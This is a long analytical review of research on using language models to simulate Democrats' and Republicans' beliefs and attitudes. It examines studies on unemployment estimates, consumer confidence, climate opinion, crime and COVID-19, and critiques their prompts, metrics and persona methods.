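The first row shows that GPT-3.5 could learn how each party had answered particular questions, which is unsurprising because it had trained on those answers. The second row looks much more impressive, because the models came within a fraction of a point of the human gap on questions they had not trained on.

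The last row gives a reason for doubt. Many of the unrealistic answers were negative unemployment rates, which made up as much as 84.52% of the answers to that question. The models apparently confused it with a training question about the percentage change in unemployment under Obama, to which nearly half of the human answers were negative. Chuang and colleagues discarded the impossible answers before calculating the gap, so the gap on the unemployment rate may be based on fewer than one in six answers.

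Only two of the held-out questions, on the unemployment rate and taxes, have an expected gap, and their individual figures don't agree with the table. After training, the gap was 91.4 on the unemployment rate, nearly four times the human one, and −6.6 on taxes, which is in the wrong direction. These average 42.4, not the 17.87 in the table. The held-out figures from before training don't match the table either, although the figures for the trained questions do. At least one set of held-out results must therefore be wrong. If the question-by-question figures are right, training exaggerated the unemployment gap and reversed the tax gap, which had almost exactly matched the human one before training.

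Chuang and colleagues nevertheless describe the trained models as strongly human-like on the held-out questions. They base this on an index that adds the size of the gap in the human direction to the fall in error after feedback. A higher score always counts as more human-like, even when the model goes further than people do. The trained models scored 31.97 and people scored 29.83, so the index rates the models as more human-like than people. An index that measured distance from the human result in either direction would avoid this problem.

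Even a clear result would have been weak evidence that a model had learned how Republicans or Democrats tend to err on unfamiliar subjects, because one of the two informative questions is close to a rewording of a training question.

### What the prompts supplied

The most serious problem with the design is that Chuang and colleagues added opinions to the personas. The Democratic personas, for example, "believe" that military spending is too high, and the Republican personas that it is too low.

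The published template leaves some doubt about which versions used these sentences. According to its notes, the persona and the request for reasoning vary by version, while the opinion is listed as varying only by party and question. The notes describe no version without an opinion. Taken literally, this means every simulated partisan received the opinions, including those given only a party label. It is less clear whether the fine-tuned models did. They had no persona, but the gap of −78 before training means GPT-3.5 must have received some information about party. The opinions appear only in an appendix to the preprint. The conference version lacks that appendix, so its readers would reasonably assume that any gap came from the personas.

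The comparison between biographies and labels can still be valid if both had the same opinions. But the opinions may account for much of the 5.23, especially on military spending, where the Democrats who gave high figures may have been responding to a sentence that called the spending too high.

The small gaps are easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 was instructed to believe that Obama did a poor job on unemployment, yet its simulated Republicans put the unemployment rate only 0.2 points higher than its simulated Democrats did. If an explicit hint changed the answer so little, the party itself probably contributed very little.

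Immigration is an exception because of the copying error in the list of opinions. If the prompts contained the same error, the model never received the intended Republican opinion. People showed their largest gap on this question, 79.8, but the simulated gap of 3.2 can't be taken as a fair measure of how much of that gap GPT-3.5 could reproduce.

The promise of money is easier to defend, because Becker's participants also had a reason to be accurate and leaving it out would have made the comparison less fair. But it may affect a model differently. A person who wants the bonus still doesn't know the unemployment rate, whereas GPT-3.5 may well have learned the figure from its training text, and a prompt that rewards accuracy could lead it to use that figure. Nobody tested the same personas without the promise, so it could explain anywhere from none to most of the missing gap.

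The biographies may have narrowed the gap in another way. GPT-4 was asked for 35 supporters of a party, with ages, ethnicities, education and occupations that reflected the US population, not that party's supporters. If GPT-4 complied, the simulated Democrats and Republicans were more alike in these traits than real ones, and any part of the human gap that comes from differences in education or age would be missing.

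### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with partisan personas on models from 2025 or 2026, although one could have been missed among the many simulation papers from those years. The closest later studies cover attitudes and perceptions rather than numerical facts. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) resembles Becker's design in that models predicted how 391 people would change their views after reading three comments by others. However, it covered attitudes toward universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* compares real and simulated partisans on perceptions, such as how open-minded or intelligent Democrats are compared with other Americans.

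*Belief-Sim* (2026) comes closer in another respect, because it simulates whether people from different demographic groups believe claims known to be true or false. But true-or-false judgments don't show the size of an error, such as whether Republicans overestimate unemployment by one percentage point or five.

The results for GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to how current models would behave. A newer model is more likely to have learned all eight answers, which could eliminate the gap. But it may also be better at staying in character, and if it has learned that Republicans in 2016 thought unemployment was worse than it was, it could overstate unemployment when playing one, even without a hint from the prompt.

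## How closely do simulated partisans match real ones on the economy, climate and crime?

Researchers studying newer models have mostly asked simulated partisans how they see conditions and what they favor, rather than asking them to estimate statistics. On the economy, the best simulations correctly predicted which way Democrats' and Republicans' views would shift but overstated how far. On climate, some models exaggerate the divide between liberals and conservatives, while others understate it. On crime, the simulations described below cover attitudes to policing, not beliefs about crime rates.

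### How ConsumerSim simulates views of the economy

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test on the economy. Its system, ConsumerSim, simulates households' answers to the five perception questions behind the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment. People say whether they are better off than a year ago, whether they expect to be better off a year from now, how they expect business conditions to develop over one year and over five, and whether it is a good time to buy major household goods.

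Each simulated household is based on a real person who answered the Michigan survey at least a year earlier. The persona includes that person's age, education, region, income, party and previous answers. The prompt also describes how the economy affects the household. For example, owning stocks ties its wealth to the market, and party shapes how it interprets the news.

Each household gets the news as two snapshots of the economy, one from the interview date and one from 30 days earlier. The snapshots are undated and randomly labeled A and B. They may include figures, such as gas prices, unemployment, inflation and stock prices, and up to 15 economic stories from the front page of *The New York Times*. A third of the households see both figures and stories, a third see only the figures and a third only the stories. Every household learns who is president and gets a few numbers that match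 its circumstances, such as rent inflation for renters.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, then plays the household. For each of the five questions, it picks the snapshot that implies a better outlook, if either does, and rates the difference as large or small. It never answers the survey questions directly. ConsumerSim keeps the household's previous answer unless the model finds a change, and usually keeps it even then. The starting probability of a new answer is 30% after a large change and about 2% after a small one. That probability rises with agreement among households of the same party and income level on the direction of the change.

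The typical error in the national index rose from 3.8 points to 24.5 when simulated households rated a single month instead of comparing two. GPT-6 Luna was much better at judging whether things had improved than at estimating how confident a household was.

A simulation can match the national index and still get the partisan gap wrong. When Lin and colleagues removed the descriptions of households' identity and circumstances, the error in the national index hardly changed. But the average correlation between simulated and real changes in the gaps between groups, including the parties, fell from 0.34 to 0.09. They then compared four language models on 20 eventful months. GPT-6 Luna tracked the national index best and the partisan gap worst, with a correlation of 0.55 for the gap, compared with 0.74 for DeepSeek's model.

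The models' training text covers those months, so the models may have recalled the index rather than forecast it. Given the dates, GPT-6 Luna reproduced past values of the index almost exactly. Without dates, it could still identify the exact month from a snapshot 81% of the time. ConsumerSim's forecasts don't seem to have relied on this knowledge, since they most outperformed repeating the previous month's index in months whose value the model could not recall. A test on events after the model's training would be more convincing.

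### The test in autumn 2026

Lin and colleagues ran such a test on US adults recruited online, with survey waves that opened on September 25, October 23 and November 20, 2026. Of the 1,999 people who took the first survey, 1,034 answered all five questions in all three waves. ConsumerSim received each person's circumstances and first-wave answers, and after that it received only public news. The researchers registered their plan in advance and named the change in each person's sentiment over the eight weeks as the main outcome. During those weeks, Democrats won control of Congress and stock prices fell.

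The table shows how the gaps between groups changed. Of the 14 comparisons, these are the five in which the real groups clearly diverged.

| Change in the gap, in index points | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats minus Republicans | +11.2 | +18.3 |
| Democrats minus independents | +7.6 | +10.9 |
| Stockholders minus people without stocks | −5.2 | −7.8 |
| At least six months of savings minus less than one month | −7.7 | −6.4 |
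| Men minus women | −5.3 | −3.6 |

ConsumerSim got the direction right in all five, and in 13 of the 14 overall. But its partisan shift in response to the autumn's events was 63% larger than the real one.

Democrats' confidence rose by 11.2 points relative to Republicans'. Lin and colleagues write that the parties "pulled apart" by this amount, which may be misleading. With a Republican in the White House, Democrats probably began the autumn less confident than Republicans, and if so, the shift brought the parties closer together.

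Across the 14 comparisons, predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.93, which fell to 0.77 without the three comparisons that involve party. The correlation does not penalize ConsumerSim for overshooting, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. It is also easy to guess that Democrats will become more positive relative to Republicans after winning an election. The 0.77 is more impressive because that guess would not produce it, although it rests on only 11 comparisons, some of which overlap (men in the sample owned stocks more often than women).

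ConsumerSim correctly predicted that Democrats as a group would become more confident relative to Republicans, but it was much worse at predicting how individuals would change. After the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.089, meaning the predictions explained less than 1% of the variation. Among people who followed economic news less than once a week, the correlation was about zero.

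ConsumerSim may have overshot on party because its prompt describes party as a filter on the news. In a separate experiment with 144 invented households, political power changed hands while every economic figure stayed the same. On a scale from −100 to 100, the simulated parties moved 13.0 points apart when the prompt gave only basic facts about each household, and 17.6 points apart when it gave the full descriptions. Most of the partisan reaction therefore came from the model itself, whereas in Chuang's experiment the added opinions may have supplied much of the gap. ConsumerSim's update rule may also have contributed, because it makes households more likely to change their answers when others in their party agree. Rerunning the autumn test without the descriptions, and then without the rule, would show how much each contributes.

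Even perfect predictions from ConsumerSim would have revealed little about partisan gaps in factual beliefs. The starting gap came from real people's answers, so the system had to predict only how that gap would change. The prompts for two thirds of its households also include the unemployment rate, so the system is unsuitable for studying what Democrats and Republicans believe that rate to be.

### Inflation forecasts without party

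Inflation forecasts are closer to factual items. Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) included them among 32 prediction tasks in *HouseholdBench*, drawn from six US household surveys. They gave 13 models each household's demographics, its recent history and the state of the economy, and asked them to predict its next answer. The demographics listed for these prompts are sex, race, education, household composition and location.

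Party is missing from that list, so the scores do not show whether models reproduce the partisan gap in inflation forecasts. That gap can be very large, as Rholes and Wabitsch's March 2025 survey showed. Where the prompt includes a household's previous forecast, some of the gap will still enter the simulation, because a model can copy a Democrat's high forecast even when the prompt omits the person's party.

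HouseholdBench helps explain ConsumerSim's design. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, predicted numerical answers with 12% less error than the assumption that people repeat their last answer. On questions that asked people for probabilities, such as how likely they thought various inflation rates were, no model beat that assumption. The models predicted that people would change their answers more often than people actually did. ConsumerSim's update rule limits that tendency, but its simulated Democrats and Republicans still shifted their views too far.

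### Climate

Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against national surveys from 2017 and 2021. Both models are now old, but the study is useful because it included factual questions for simulated Americans about whether global warming is happening and what causes it. It also included a question about how worried they were, which is closer to a perception item.

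The models did badly when given only demographic descriptions. Nearly all of their simulated respondents believed that warming is happening, compared with about 73% of American adults, according to a summary from George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication (2024). The models also reproduced beliefs about the causes of warming less accurately with demographics alone than with information about people's views on the issue.

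This looks like the hyper-accuracy that Aher and colleagues found, but that can't be the whole explanation. In both survey years, a model given only demographics produced the highest share of "very worried" answers, above the share among real respondents. How worried to be is not a question with a correct answer, so these models also seem to have leaned toward concern about the climate in general.

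Lee and colleagues report that the results improved when they added information about how important people considered global warming, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they were aware of the scientific consensus. GPT-4's accuracy on beliefs and attitudes then ranged from 53% to 91%.

Some of that improvement must come from giving the model information that nearly contains the answer. Someone who knows that scientists agree about global warming and considers it important very probably believes that it is happening. The accuracy figures are also hard to judge without a baseline. If accuracy means the share of people whose answer GPT-4 got right, a model that always answered "yes" would score about 73% on whether warming is happening.

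The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication summary does not break the results down by party, but it reports that even the best set-up underestimated how many Black Americans believe warming is happening. Matching the national total therefore did not guarantee accurate estimates for the groups within it.

A later study compares liberals with conservatives. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models, including GPT-5, the profiles of 978 people from a national survey. The profiles covered ideology, race, gender, age, education, income, region and religion, but not views on climate. The main results pool 20 climate-opinion questions, so they don't separate factual beliefs from attitudes.

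The models' answers varied 27.9% less than people's did. Kim and colleagues call the general pattern compression, in which models overstate the concern of less concerned groups and understate that of more concerned groups. If this held for ideology, every simulated gap between liberals and conservatives would be too small.

The models understated some political gaps in climate concern and overstated others. Relative to moderates, and with other traits held constant, they understated concern by an estimated 2.9 points among liberals and 7.7 points among very conservative people. They overstated it by 1.0 point among people who were merely conservative, which could be due to chance. By these estimates, the models made the gap between liberals and conservatives about 4 points too small and the gap between liberals and the very conservative about 5 points too large.

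The errors also depend on the model. Relative to moderates, GPT-5's simulated conservatives were 2.7 points less concerned about the climate than real conservatives, while those of Llama 3, a freely downloadable model from Meta, were 7.5 points more concerned. The two models erred in opposite directions on liberals too. A researcher who used only one of them could conclude that language models exaggerate conservatives' views or that they make conservatives too moderate, depending on the model.

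### Crime

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) simulated answers to 84 attitude questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They included questions on police and criminal justice but deliberately left out questions of factual knowledge. Crime would be a good subject for a factual test, because estimates could be checked against published figures.

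The study used GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. In one version, the model played members of a group, such as very conservative white women, and answered each question twenty times. In the other, it directly estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimates were closer to the human results in 77% of comparisons across all 84 questions, not just those on policing. This supports the earlier finding by Meister and colleagues that models describe groups better than they impersonate them.

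None of this can replace a simulation of beliefs about crime rates, since someone can favor longer sentences and still know that crime has fallen. In the 2024 experiment on climate and crime described earlier, some Democrats gave extreme answers about race and crime that did not appear in the paid estimates. A model that had learned mainly from what people say about crime might reproduce those answers and carry them over into its numerical estimates, even though real partisans' estimates hardly differed.

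### Memorized polls or inference?

A model can match partisans' answers by inferring their views or by reproducing poll results from its training text. The survey data Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini's training text runs to October of that year. They thought it unlikely that the text included results broken down by demographic group, but they could not rule it out.

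Asking new questions is one way to keep a model from relying on its memory of published polls. The polling company Verasight compared synthetic answers with those of 1,500 real adults and found that the synthetic ones failed on new questions and on subgroups. A model that relies on published polls would be expected to fail on both, because new questions have no published polls and polls report national totals more often than the views of subgroups such as young Republicans. But new questions may just be harder, so the failures don't prove that the model was relying on memory.

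The best evidence that models can infer partisan views, rather than repeat polls from their training text, comes from a model trained before the polls were taken. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, to simulate partisan views of COVID-19. The prompt introduced the speaker as either a conservative Republican who had voted for Trump or a liberal Democrat who had voted for Clinton, and said the speaker thought the other party had been a disaster. It then mentioned a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, named a controversy such as mask mandates, and ended with a sentence for GPT-3 to finish.

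They covered 49 issues in 179 wordings. For each wording, they collected 500 completions per side, or 179,000 in all. A second program scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to one phrase or its opposite, for example "good idea" or "bad idea". A prediction counted as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in surveys from the pandemic.

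On questions about COVID-19, GPT-3 got the direction of the partisan gap right in 84% of cases. Its training data contained no polls on COVID-19, so it must have extended what it had learned about the two parties to a new subject. On 37 questions about established issues, including climate change and policing, most wordings gave the right direction for 35, or 95%. The two figures use slightly different scoring, but they suggest that familiarity with an issue helps somewhat but isn't necessary.

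The 84% is easier to reach than it sounds, because guessing would be right about half the time and many of the issues are closely related. A model that had learned only that conservatives dislike government mandates would do well on mandates for masks, vaccines, students and government workers. The score also doesn't measure the size of the difference.

That may reconcile this result with Verasight's. A model can predict which party will support a policy more without predicting accurately whether the split will be 55 to 45 or 80 to 20, and a pollster needs the percentages. ConsumerSim likewise predicted the direction but not the size of the partisan shift after its model's training had ended.

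GPT-3 also succeeded mostly on attitude questions and did worse on questions about the virus itself. Simulated liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on whether masks slow the spread. Simulated conservatives were more alarmed than simulated liberals about the danger of the virus, the reverse of the pattern among real people. The two groups did not differ on whether the virus came from a laboratory or a wild animal unless the prompt mentioned China, which made simulated conservatives more likely to say a laboratory.

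Kozlowski and colleagues asked GPT-3 to justify its answers about the danger of the virus. The conservative answers often described the virus as a threat from abroad, or even a Chinese bioweapon, while the liberal answers that expressed no fear tended to cite trust in the government and scientists to deal with it. Both are plausible extensions of what each side was saying in 2019. Conservatives might have rallied around that view of the virus, but they didn't, so the prediction was wrong. Some justifications also contained invented facts, such as a claim that the virus had killed about 60% of those infected.

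GPT-3 showed no partisan gap when asked directly whether masks work, but it produced one when asked to explain a position on mask mandates. Simulated liberals argued that masks catch droplets, while simulated conservatives doubted that masks prevent illness.

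## Why are simulated partisans more uniform and predictable than real ones?

A simulation can make the gap between Democrats and Republicans too small and still exaggerate how far party determines what a person believes, because that also depends on how much people within each party differ from one another.

In the earlier invented example about unemployment, real Republicans' average estimate was 2 percentage points higher than real Democrats', and the simulated gap was only 0.3 points. Suppose that the standard deviation within each party (a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average) is 4 points for real estimates and 0.2 points for simulated ones. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the standardized gap, which researchers often call Cohen's d.

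| Invented example | Real people | Simulated partisans |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, in percentage points | 2 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 4 | 0.2 |
| Standardized gap | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of all variation that party explains | 6% | 36% |
| Chance that a random Republican's estimate is above a random Democrat's | 64% | 86% |

(The last two rows assume parties of equal size, and the last also assumes bell-shaped distributions.) The simulated gap is about a seventh of the real one, yet party explains six times as much of the variation in the simulation. A researcher who used this simulation to plan a survey would conclude that fewer than ten people per party were enough to detect the gap reliably, when the real number is about 64.

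### Same gap, different spread

Something similar happens in actual simulations. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* compared how real and simulated partisans rate each party's supporters on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table shows the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of Democrats. The standard deviations are calculated from the other two columns.

| | Gap | Standardized gap | Implied standard deviation |
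|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o and Mixtral produced the same partisan gap, about three quarters of the human one, so the two simulations would look equally good if judged by the gap alone. But GPT-4o's simulated partisans were less than half as varied as real people, while Mixtral's were more varied than real people.

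Mixtral was a base model, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. GPT-4o had that training, and *Deep Binding* attributes much of the uniformity to it. When the researchers had a chat model write a Democrat's life story, it produced Alex Rivera, a software engineer who runs half-marathons and plays in an indie-rock band. Its characters tended to be young professionals in technology, whatever demographics the prompt specified. The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because GPT-4o also received notes on each life story from simulated experts, such as a psychologist, and reasoned step by step before answering.

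When GPT-3.5 played respondents to the American National Election Study in 2023, its ratings of political and social groups already varied much less than the real respondents' ratings. The same prompt also gave noticeably milder ratings in July than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model, a kind of instability that a survey of people would not have.

### Belief in false claims

Choi and colleagues measured how well a person's profile predicts their answers, which is a more direct test of predictability. It is also one of the few tests that use mostly factual items. Besides the 2023 health survey described earlier, they used a 2025 survey of 377 Americans about climate change and a 2020 survey of 708 South Koreans about the politics of the pandemic. One climate claim was that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity. One Korean claim was that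 buying masks at a pharmacy would leak personal information for use in election fraud. (A few items mix fact with judgment, such as the claim that the Paris climate treaty is useless for protecting the environment.)

The researchers fitted one statistical model to the human answers and another to the simulated ones, each predicting belief from a respondent's profile. They tested each model on respondents left out of the fitting. A score of 0 means the profile predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts the answers perfectly.

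| Variation in belief explained by the profile | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Health, United States | 0.07 | 0.69–0.83 |
| Climate, United States | 0.10 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.23 | 0.74–0.75 |

The ranges cover three versions of the prompt. One put the person's social contacts first, another put them last, and a third replaced individual survey answers with summary scores. None brought the simulation close to the human figure.

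The contrast is real, but two features of the design probably exaggerate it. Before fitting the statistical model, Choi and colleagues averaged the simulated answers across 13 combinations of model and answering method. Averaging removes random variation, which the human answers still contain. If the 13 sets of answers shared the same predictable part and their random parts were independent, a score of 0.20 for single answers would produce about 0.76 after averaging. A score of 0.20 would still be twice the human figure for climate, but not seven times. The prompt also told the models to answer "Based ONLY on the profile", which amounts to telling them to be predictable from it. Real respondents also draw on things the profile leaves out, such as a documentary they saw last week.

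### A good guess is a poor simulation

The simulated answers were not bad predictions. In the climate survey, their correlation with real people's beliefs was 0.29. The statistical model, which had been fitted to real answers, explained 10% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. The language models therefore got nearly as much out of the profiles as that method did, and the same was true of the health survey. (The comparison is rough because the two correlations are of different kinds.)

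If 60% of people with a certain profile believe a claim, the best guess about any one of them is that they believe it. A simulation that makes this guess every time is right more often than any alternative, but it makes a group that splits 60 to 40 look unanimous. To reproduce the group, a model would have to give the less likely answer 40% of the time, and give it for the right people. Averaging the answers of many models makes the result even more like a best guess.

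This may also explain why believing a claim and sharing it are so closely correlated in simulated respondents. Among real people, the correlation was 0.61 for health claims, 0.42 for climate claims and 0.34 for the Korean claims. In the simulations, it was at least 0.90 for both American surveys and about 0.75 for the Korean one. Real people share claims they doubt, because the claims are funny or help their side, and keep quiet about claims they accept, but simulated respondents rarely do either. Sharing a claim differs from answering a survey question, but if the pattern also holds for survey answers, these simulations would be a poor tool for studying expressive responding.

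### Too much politics, too few friends

The models also relied on different parts of the profile. Choi and colleagues pooled the human and simulated answers and checked which traits had a different relationship with belief in the two groups. The largest differences involved political leaning, trust in science and use of social media, and the simulations tended to give these traits too much weight. (The climate profiles had no measure of trust in science, so that result comes from the other two surveys.)

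Social networks, by contrast, had too little effect on the simulated answers. The profiles described people's regular contacts, including which of them knew one another and, in the health survey, their politics. Removing this information from the analysis made the human answers harder to predict in all three surveys, but it made little or no difference for the simulated answers. A conservative whose friends are mostly liberal may differ from one whose friends are all conservative, but the simulations hardly distinguished between them.

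To find out why, Choi and colleagues examined about 42,600 of the models' chains of thought. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and social contacts came up rarely. The researchers also used OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute for AI's tool for searching the training text of its OLMo models, to look for each trait together with "misinformation" or "disinformation". They kept 187 passages, many of which linked a trait such as trust in science to misinformation in a consistent direction.

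The search shows that a model could have learned these links from its training text, but not that they caused the simulated answers. A search for passages that mention both trust in science and misinformation will naturally find some that connect them. The search also covered only OLMo's training text, because the companies behind GPT-5.1 and Grok, which were also in the study, don't publish theirs. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with such passages and one without, and compare how much weight each gives to political leaning.

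### How much party alone explains

Choi's scores cover the whole profile, but *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* isolates party. It also avoids the averaging problem by scoring individual answers. It compared three recent models with three US surveys of policy and other attitudes. The table shows the results for one survey, in which 622 people answered 14 questions on climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 matches the human figure.

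| Simulated figure relative to the human one | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated topics | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

On these attitudes, unlike in Chuang's experiment on factual items, the simulated gap was too large and the spread too small. Both errors exaggerate the importance of party. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's model and the most capable of the three, the standardized gap was roughly five times the human one. The procedure may explain some of this. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 14 questions at once, which could make its answers more consistent with each other, while the other two models answered each question separately.

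The last row shows what these simulated people are like. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold views that fit together as an ideology. A real Democrat may want both stricter rules for banks and lower taxes, while simulated Democrats mostly follow the party line on everything. Knowing one of their opinions therefore tells you a lot about the others.

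### Meeting a typical Republican

People can learn something from a simulated partisan even when it is a caricature. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans how much they cared about buying environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants also estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer, then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o playing that typical member. The researchers separately scored GPT-4o's answers to the same questions as a Democrat and as a Republican.

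| Average on a scale of 1 to 5 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Real attitudes | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Simulated partisan | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Other party's estimate | 2.16 | 3.96 |

The simulated partisans were 1.49 points apart, about three and a half times the real gap of 0.42. Even so, the simulated Republican was more accurate than Democrats' own estimate of Republicans, with an error of 0.64 points compared with 1.57. Democrats thought Republicans opposed green products, but the average Republican mildly favored them. Republicans' estimate of Democrats, however, was more accurate than the simulated Democrat.

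The attitudes have no correct answer, but an estimate of the other party's average can be checked against what that party's members report, so it counts as a factual item. Democrats in particular badly misjudged the Republican average.

After the conversation, both parties' estimates became more accurate, by 0.39 points on average. Republicans improved less, but they did improve, even though the simulated Democrat they talked to was less accurate than they were. This may be because their average guess was slightly too low and the simulated Democrat's was too high, so a small move toward it would also have been a move toward the truth. The study had no comparison group for this measure, so some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions a second time.

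A single "typical Republican" cannot show how much Republicans disagree. Their attitudes toward green products had a standard deviation of 1.06, more than twice the gap between the parties, so many Republicans care more about these products than the average Democrat does. Someone who talks to one simulated Republican may get a better idea of the average attitude without learning how widely attitudes vary.

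### Longer life stories

One way to make simulated people less alike is to give each one a longer backstory. *Deep Binding* had base models answer ten interview questions on subjects such as childhood, neighborhood, health and politics, with each answer building on the previous ones. Another model rejected answers that contradicted the story so far or contained stray computer code. This produced about 40,000 backstories, which the researchers matched to survey respondents by demographics and party.

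They measured the distance between the simulated and human distributions of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. When Mistral Small simulated Democrats rating the two parties, the distance fell from 0.174 with a list of demographic facts to 0.080 with life stories. For simulated Republicans, it fell from 0.215 to 0.136. The headline improvement is 87%, but most gains were smaller, and shorter life stories from an earlier project had already produced many of them. With Qwen2.5-72B, the shorter stories matched real Republicans' ratings more closely than the long ones did.

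In a separate test of what partisans think the other side feels about them, rejecting contradictory answers reduced the distance by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans. More stories and longer ones also helped. One of the ten interview questions asks about political views, so part of the benefit may come from a direct statement of the person's politics rather than from the richness of the story.

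Even if simulated partisans' answers are distributed more like real people's, the individual partisans may not hold stable views. An even split between two answers looks the same whether each member of the group holds a firm view or answers at random each time. *Deep Binding* compared distributions and gaps, which cannot distinguish these cases.

### Disagreeing with one's own party

*Latent-Predisposition Personas* addresses that problem by asking simulated people the same questions twice. When real respondents answered again after ten days, they switched sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Qwen's simulated respondents switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when the researchers used common remedies for uniformity, such as a higher temperature, short life stories or a reminder that real people hold mixed views. These remedies mostly made each simulated person's answers more random.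 The reminder also made simulated supporters of the same party more alike in every model and survey.

(This is not quite a verdict on *Deep Binding*. The life stories in this comparison were much shorter, and chat models wrote them.)

The proposed alternative gives each persona lasting disagreements with its own party. One simulated strong Democrat is "somewhat more conservative" on climate than most people who share his general politics, and "noticeably more liberal" on regulating banks. The researchers draw these deviations at random, along with a level of interest in politics and a set of personal values. Following Converse, they give no deviations to personas with a strong interest in politics, while those with little interest deviate on about four in five topics. They then raise the probability of each persona's most likely answers, so that it answers more consistently, and shift the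 results to match real survey totals for each party.

The researchers measured the gain by comparing the correlations among simulated answers with those among human answers. On the 14-question survey, two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on this measure. When Qwen's personas were 90% as consistent as people, the best older method had an error of 2.15 and the new method 1.65, so the new method removed about half of the error above the 1.10 difference between human samples. Across two models and three surveys, the same calculation gives reductions of 18% to 66%, though the smallest could be due to chance. Qwen's new personas also switched sides in 7.4% of cases, about as often as people did.

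Most of the benefit seems to come from the deviations. Without them, the error rose for both models, and replacing all the new traits with hobbies and daily routines made Qwen's results considerably worse, so a longer prompt alone was not enough. But the benefit did not extend to topics that the persona left out. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the method did better than the alternatives when the researchers used only national totals, but worse than the simple reminder about mixed views when they also matched the totals for each party. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each deviation to every question on a topic, so a simulated Democrat who was more conservative on taxes gave more conservative answers to every tax question.

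### Would the repairs work for facts?

Neither fix has been tested on figures such as the unemployment rate. All three surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* ask about attitudes. *Deep Binding* comes closest, with questions about how the other party rates people, which can be checked against that party's actual ratings. Real partisans exaggerate these ratings, and for one party the error was 1.18 points. On this item, Qwen2.5-72B's error was 4.50 points when its personas were lists of demographic facts and 1.06 when they were life stories, which is close to the error of real partisans.

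It is unclear whether the method based on deviations would carry over to factual beliefs. Matching each party's survey totals would defeat the purpose of a study of partisan gaps, because the real gap would then be an input. And describing someone as "more conservative than most Democrats" on the economy doesn't indicate whether they think unemployment is 5% or 12%. For factual items, the lasting differences would probably have to concern knowledge and exposure, such as whether a person follows economic news, which sources they use and whether a relative has just lost a job. The false claims in Choi's study would be a good test, because the human answers already exist and the profiles record where people get their information.

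## Does the model still know the right answer while it plays a partisan?

A model playing a partisan often still knows the right answer. A model that answers wrongly in role can usually answer correctly when asked the same question as an ordinary assistant, and researchers can sometimes tell true statements from false ones using its internal activity while it is in character. But the best evidence comes from models playing flat-earthers and historical figures. Only one study described here examined the internal activity of models playing Democrats and Republicans. In that study, the activity still distinguished true from false for ordinary facts, but whether it marked a claim the parties dispute as true or false depended on which side the model was playing.

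### Three explanations for a wrong answer

Suppose a model playing a Republican puts the unemployment rate in December 2016 at 7%, when it was a little under 5%. The model may be able to recall the correct figure but, like an actor, give the answer it predicts a Republican would give. Playing the role may instead make the model fail to recall the figure or make mistakes in working it out. Or the model may favor evidence that suits the persona, as people sometimes do when they want to reach a particular conclusion.

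To separate these explanations, a researcher can have the model answer the same question as itself, answer it in role, and predict, out of role, what a typical Republican would say. Each of these should happen in a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. Only questions that the model gets right as itself are useful, because otherwise a wrong answer in role may just mean that it doesn't know. It also helps to include some questions unrelated to politics, such as the melting point of lead.

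| Explanation | Answer in role | Questions unrelated to politics |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what the persona would say | Matches the model's prediction for the persona | Stay correct, unless the model expects such people to get them wrong |
| Impaired recall or reasoning | Need not match the prediction or favor the party | Get worse |
| Weighing evidence in the persona's favor | Leans toward the party and shifts more with welcome evidence than with unwelcome evidence | Stay correct |

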